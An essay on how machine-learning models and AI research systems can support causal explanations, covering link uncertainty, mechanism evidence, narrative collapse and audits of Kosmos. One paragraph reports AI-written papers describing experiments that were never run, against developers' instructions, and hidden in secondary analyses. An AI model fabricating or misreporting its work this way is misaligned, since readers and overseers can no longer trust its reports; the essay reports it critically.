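Philosophers of science disagree about what stops an accurate model from explaining the phenomenon it models. One possible obstacle is opacity, since nobody can follow how a large neural network reaches its output. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

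Sullivan starts with a fully transparent model. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without showing that they did so in any real one. Recording every coin's moves would not have helped show that real cities became segregated this way, but research on real people's preferences provided some limited support many years later.

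Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks. The first classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can add to their understanding. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which makes the number of tests uninformative. This suggests the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so it offers little more than hypotheses about disease.

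The third network looked at photographs from dating websites and judged which of two people described themselves as gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the link between the network's judgments and the theory is missing, however accurate the judgments are.

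In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan names Räz and Beisbart among those who disagree. They accept that an opaque network can suggest where to look next, but consider this a weak kind of understanding. To explain why something happens, they argue, one must also know why the network predicts well, because it may be right for the wrong reasons. They give the pneumonia model as one example. They also deny that understanding the network and understanding its link to the world are separate problems, since finding out which features the network relies on helps with both.

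The melanoma example is weaker than it looks because, although doctors know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, the network may not use the same signs. Pathologists also know a lot about what tumours look like, yet the biomarker networks that Dawood and colleagues tested still seemed to rely on features that merely accompany the biomarker.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain, and proposes treating them as phenomenological models. Such a model describes a regularity without identifying what produces it, as Kepler's ellipses described planetary orbits before Newton explained them. On this view, the model already has an empirical connection to the world because it found a real dependency in data, but researchers still don't know the causal mechanism behind that dependency. Jensen calls this mechanism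 uncertainty.

All of them could agree that the pneumonia model did not show that asthma protects anyone. In a later reply to critics, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan describes the asthma pattern as a real empirical link that did not represent what the doctors wanted to know. The positions differ over what to do next, and the history of the case partly supports each. The team noticed the problem because one of its methods produced readable rules, so opacity matters for finding out which claims need checking. But inspecting the models could not show whether intensive care, early arrival or selective admission was responsible for the pattern, which supports Sullivan.

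Jensen's term fits the asthma case best, because nobody doubted the association. It fits less well when a network may have learned patterns specific to one hospital's scanner, because researchers cannot yet be sure that the dependency exists outside their own data. They need to establish that before they investigate the mechanism.

*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2025) argues that building machine-learning models is mostly independent of the theories of the field that uses them, which affects how easily the same methods move between fields. This is compatible with the earlier finding that no algorithm learns without a bias, because a preference for smooth curves or short lists of inputs is not an assumption about the subject being studied. Knowledge of the subject still enters through the choice of inputs and outcomes. The developers of Deep Patient,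 for example, left out HIV because infection depends so much on behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot defend a mechanism by claiming that they assumed nothing.

### Evidence of a difference and evidence of a mechanism

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause normally takes two kinds of evidence, a view that has been influential in the philosophy of medicine. Evidence of difference-making shows that Y varies with X once other explanations have been dealt with, as in a trial or an adjusted comparison. Evidence of a mechanism shows that something connects X to Y. Each covers a weakness in the other. A difference may come from a confounder, and a known mechanism is some reason to think it does not. Even with a real mechanism, X may have no overall effect on Y, because it also acts on Y in the opposite direction by another route.

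A plausible mechanism is not enough to establish a cause. HDL particles carry cholesterol away from tissues, so it is reasonable to expect them to protect the heart. But people whose genes raise their HDL cholesterol had about as many heart attacks as other people.

One objection to requiring a mechanism is that medicine has accepted many causes without one. Doctors used aspirin against pain for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. A large randomised trial can also, on its own, rule out confounding, so it is unclear what a mechanism would add. Defenders can reply that the requirement is only for evidence that some mechanism exists, which a good trial can also supply, but this makes the requirement much weaker. A more useful defence is that knowing the mechanism helps to predict effects in patients and conditions that the trial did not cover.

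The history of epidemic disease supports this defence. According to McCormick, nineteenth-century doctors had good evidence for the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Foul smells, damp and poor drainage predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up cities often improved health, even though the supposed mechanism was wrong. The mistake would have mattered to anyone choosing between getting rid of a smell and getting rid of contaminated water. Researchers could distinguish bad air from contaminated water as the cause only when they compared people who drank from different water sources, and later isolated the microbes.

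How much detail a mechanism needs depends on the question. The philosopher Marco Nathan, quoted in *the compulsion for pseudo mechanisms*, notes that Mendel never described how plants transmit their hereditary factors. McCormick nevertheless treats Mendel's work as a successful discovery of a mechanism, because its rules correctly predict the results of new crosses. Both descriptions are fair, because the rules were enough for a plant breeder, but a biologist who wanted to know when they fail would need to understand the underlying physical process.

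### Narrative collapse

A language model can write a plausible mechanism for almost any association, including a false one. This can lead to what McCormick calls narrative collapse, where the data are compatible with several mechanisms but the model presents one fluent story, or a tidy list of factors, that readers naturally take as settled. People do this too, but McCormick's concern is that language models make it quick and easy. McCormick leaves open how often current systems do it.

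Listing possible factors may not avoid the problem, because the reader also needs to know which explanations exclude each other, what each one assumes, and what evidence would distinguish them. Conversation can make the problem worse, because a system that commits to one mechanism early may elaborate on it in later answers when it should reconsider it.

McCormick proved that in cases like the peas, where two mechanisms produce identical data but imply different answers, any method that gives a single answer is wrong at least half the time under one of the mechanisms. This is because the method's chances of giving the two answers cannot add up to more than 100%.

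In the worked example, X occurs together with Y in two populations, but for different reasons in each. The question is whether X causes Y.

| Method | Wrong if an unrecorded Z produces the association | Wrong if X causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "X causes Y" | 100% | 0% |
| Answers "X causes Y" 90% of the time, otherwise "no effect" | 90% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Answers "either; a trial would find 35% in both groups, or 50% against 20%" | 0% | 0% |

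The coin toss has the lowest worst-case error of any method that gives a single answer, which shows how little the data help with this question. If three mechanisms give three different answers, the worst-case error is at least two thirds. The worst-case error is not necessarily the error rate to expect in practice. If an analyst knows that nine out of ten such associations in a field come from confounding, always answering "no effect" will be wrong only one time in ten, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. The method in the last row does better than all the others because it describes an experiment that would settle the question instead of giving a single answer.

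McCormick agrees that better data help identify the true mechanism when they include new settings, interventions or measurements closer to the cause, but not when they only add more records of the same kind. This is a reply to the objection that bigger models and more data will eventually select the true mechanism. A stronger AI system could bring in more knowledge from elsewhere or think of a better experiment, but it cannot identify the mechanism from the same records alone.

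Others would choose the simplest explanation. In the example, that is that X causes Y, since it needs no hidden variable, but this choice would be right in one population and wrong in the other. McCormick replies that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the world. Researchers may make it, but they should specify what they mean by simple, which alternatives they excluded only for being less simple, and what result would prove them wrong.

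A more serious worry is that this standard would rule out most useful science, which often proceeds on partial evidence. McCormick accepts that partial evidence is useful. Researchers can use it to exclude some explanations, limit the possible size of an effect, and act provisionally without knowing the mechanism. The standard applies only to those who claim to have found a mechanism that will hold under intervention. They should either show what makes their answer unique or report the alternatives that remain.

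### Error rates in AI research systems

A test of Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, gives some idea of where such errors occur. Given a dataset and an objective, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and writing reports in which every statement cites either the system's code or a publication. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the citations. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

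| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations are usually interpretations, so the overall figure of 79.4% overstates how much a reader should trust the reports on why something happens. Citations also help less with interpretations, because a reader can rerun the code and look up the paper but won't find the step that connects them in either one.

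One of the reports concerns mice whose brains researchers had protected from injury by cooling. Kosmos found that the building blocks of nucleotides had decreased and finished nucleotides had increased. It concluded that cells were recycling old material and tried to rule out that they were making new nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot settle this, because they show how much of each substance was present at one time, not how fast it was moving through each pathway. The amount of a substance can rise because cells make more of it or because they use less.

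Kosmos reached the same conclusion as the scientists who had collected the data, and its estimates for the 15 substances that changed most matched theirs almost perfectly (R² of 0.998). This agreement is good evidence that Kosmos analysed the data correctly, but it adds little support for the recycling explanation because both analyses used the same measurements.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation by comparing each with the results expected from randomly chosen genes.

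| Hypothesis | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly through the gene p53 | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells switch on a group of genes | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
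| Twelve genes predict which prostate cancers return after treatment | Ranks pairs of patients correctly 61.3% of the time (chance is 50%) | 1.66% | Uncertain |

The prostate verdict is "uncertain" because the 12 genes ranked patients well, but 37% of random gene sets had at least as large an effect on risk. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the set mostly reflects how fast the tumour cells are dividing, which many gene sets would also reflect. For p53, "refuted" seems too strong for evidence from only four cell lines, and "no support" would be more accurate.

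The CDO1 result also needs weaker wording. The audit calls CDO1 a regulator, but nobody changed its activity. The genes whose activity it predicts are especially active in one subtype of breast cancer. If CDO1 is also more active in that subtype, the subtype could account for the correlation. The audit also used the same 16 cell lines that Kosmos had already analysed, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, the search itself would explain why CDO1 ranks in the top 0.39%. A fair test of the correlation would use new cell lines. Testing whether CDO1 regulates these genes would involve switching it off.

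*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes AI-written papers that report findings their figures do not support. Some describe extra experiments that nobody ran, even though the developers had told the writing system not to do this. The invented experiments tended to appear in the secondary analyses, which reviewers check less closely. Supporting evidence for a mechanism often comes from such analyses, so a reader should check that each one has a record of an actual run.

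These figures date from 2025, and newer systems probably make fewer mistakes in analysis. But the question about the mice needed a different measurement, so better analysis would not have settled it.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Verbs such as "drives", "regulates", "reduces" and "contributes to" make a causal claim, even in a paper that elsewhere describes its results as associations. The table lists some wordings and the minimum evidence needed to justify each.

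| Wording | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X predicts Y in cases like these | A held-out test without leakage | Asthma and survival in the 78 hospitals |
| X may cause Y | An association, with the rival explanations listed | Gut bacteria and depression |
| X changes Y, provided that a stated assumption holds | An estimate from an adjustment set or an instrument | LDL cholesterol and heart attacks, from genetic variants |
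| X changes Y in cases like these | A randomised experiment | Facebook advertisements and purchases |
| X changes Y through M | An experiment on Y, and tests that change or measure M | Enterololin and the bacterial complex that it blocks |

A claim's scope needs as much care as its verb. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) checks AI-written conclusions with a strict rule that would also suit human authors' conclusions. A statement counts as supported only if it follows from the source without further assumptions and the source is at least as broad in scope. "Asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia" fails both requirements when the source is a set of hospital records.

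*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) applies similar discipline to claims about AI itself. Its example is the claim that a system called the AI Scientist autonomously performs scientific discovery. The evidence is that the system generated ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments, and wrote papers good enough for a workshop. The paper suggests saying instead that the system automates much of the work of producing machine-learning papers under restricted conditions, which is still a strong claim but no longer covers all of science.

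McCormick proposes that authors attach a mechanism card to claims about mechanisms. The card lists their assumptions about the mechanism and about how the measurements relate to it, and what can be concluded from the data under those assumptions. It must also include at least one falsifier, a result that would rule the mechanism out. If several mechanisms remain possible, the authors should report all of them, along with any conclusions that hold under every one.

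The card below covers the usual explanation of the asthma finding, that asthmatics died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed mechanism | A history of asthma led doctors to choose intensive care, which prevented deaths |
| Assumptions about the mechanism | Intensive care lowers the risk for these patients, and asthma does not itself make pneumonia milder |
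| Assumptions about the records | Staff recorded asthma equally often for patients who lived and patients who died |
| What the data settle | Among adults in hospital with pneumonia, those with recorded asthma died less often under the usual care |
| What they leave open | Why this happened, and how asthmatics would do at home |
| Surviving alternatives | Asthmatics sought help sooner; doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia; several causes acted together |
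| Falsifier | In hospitals that treat asthmatics like everyone else, asthmatics who arrive equally ill still die less often |
| Wording the evidence allows | "Patients with asthma died less often in these hospitals, probably because of more intensive treatment. The records cannot show whether home treatment would be safe." |

Filling in the card raises the possibility that some patients arrived too ill to describe their medical history. If staff then recorded no asthma, the sickest asthmatics would count as non-asthmatics, and asthma would look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole pattern, but someone with access to the original files could check.

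The choice of a test that could falsify the proposed mechanism also needs care. Comparing asthmatics with other patients among those who stayed out of intensive care could mislead, because both asthma and severe illness send people there, which makes intensive care a collider. The asthmatics left on the ordinary wards would mostly be the mildest cases, so they would do well even if the mechanism were correct.

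The surviving explanations have different implications for home treatment. If intensive care saved the asthmatics, sending them home would be dangerous, but if they had milder pneumonia, some of them might be safe there. It was reasonable for the doctors to keep asthmatics in hospital until someone had better evidence. Admitting a patient who would have recovered at home wastes money, but sending home a patient who needed intensive care can be fatal.
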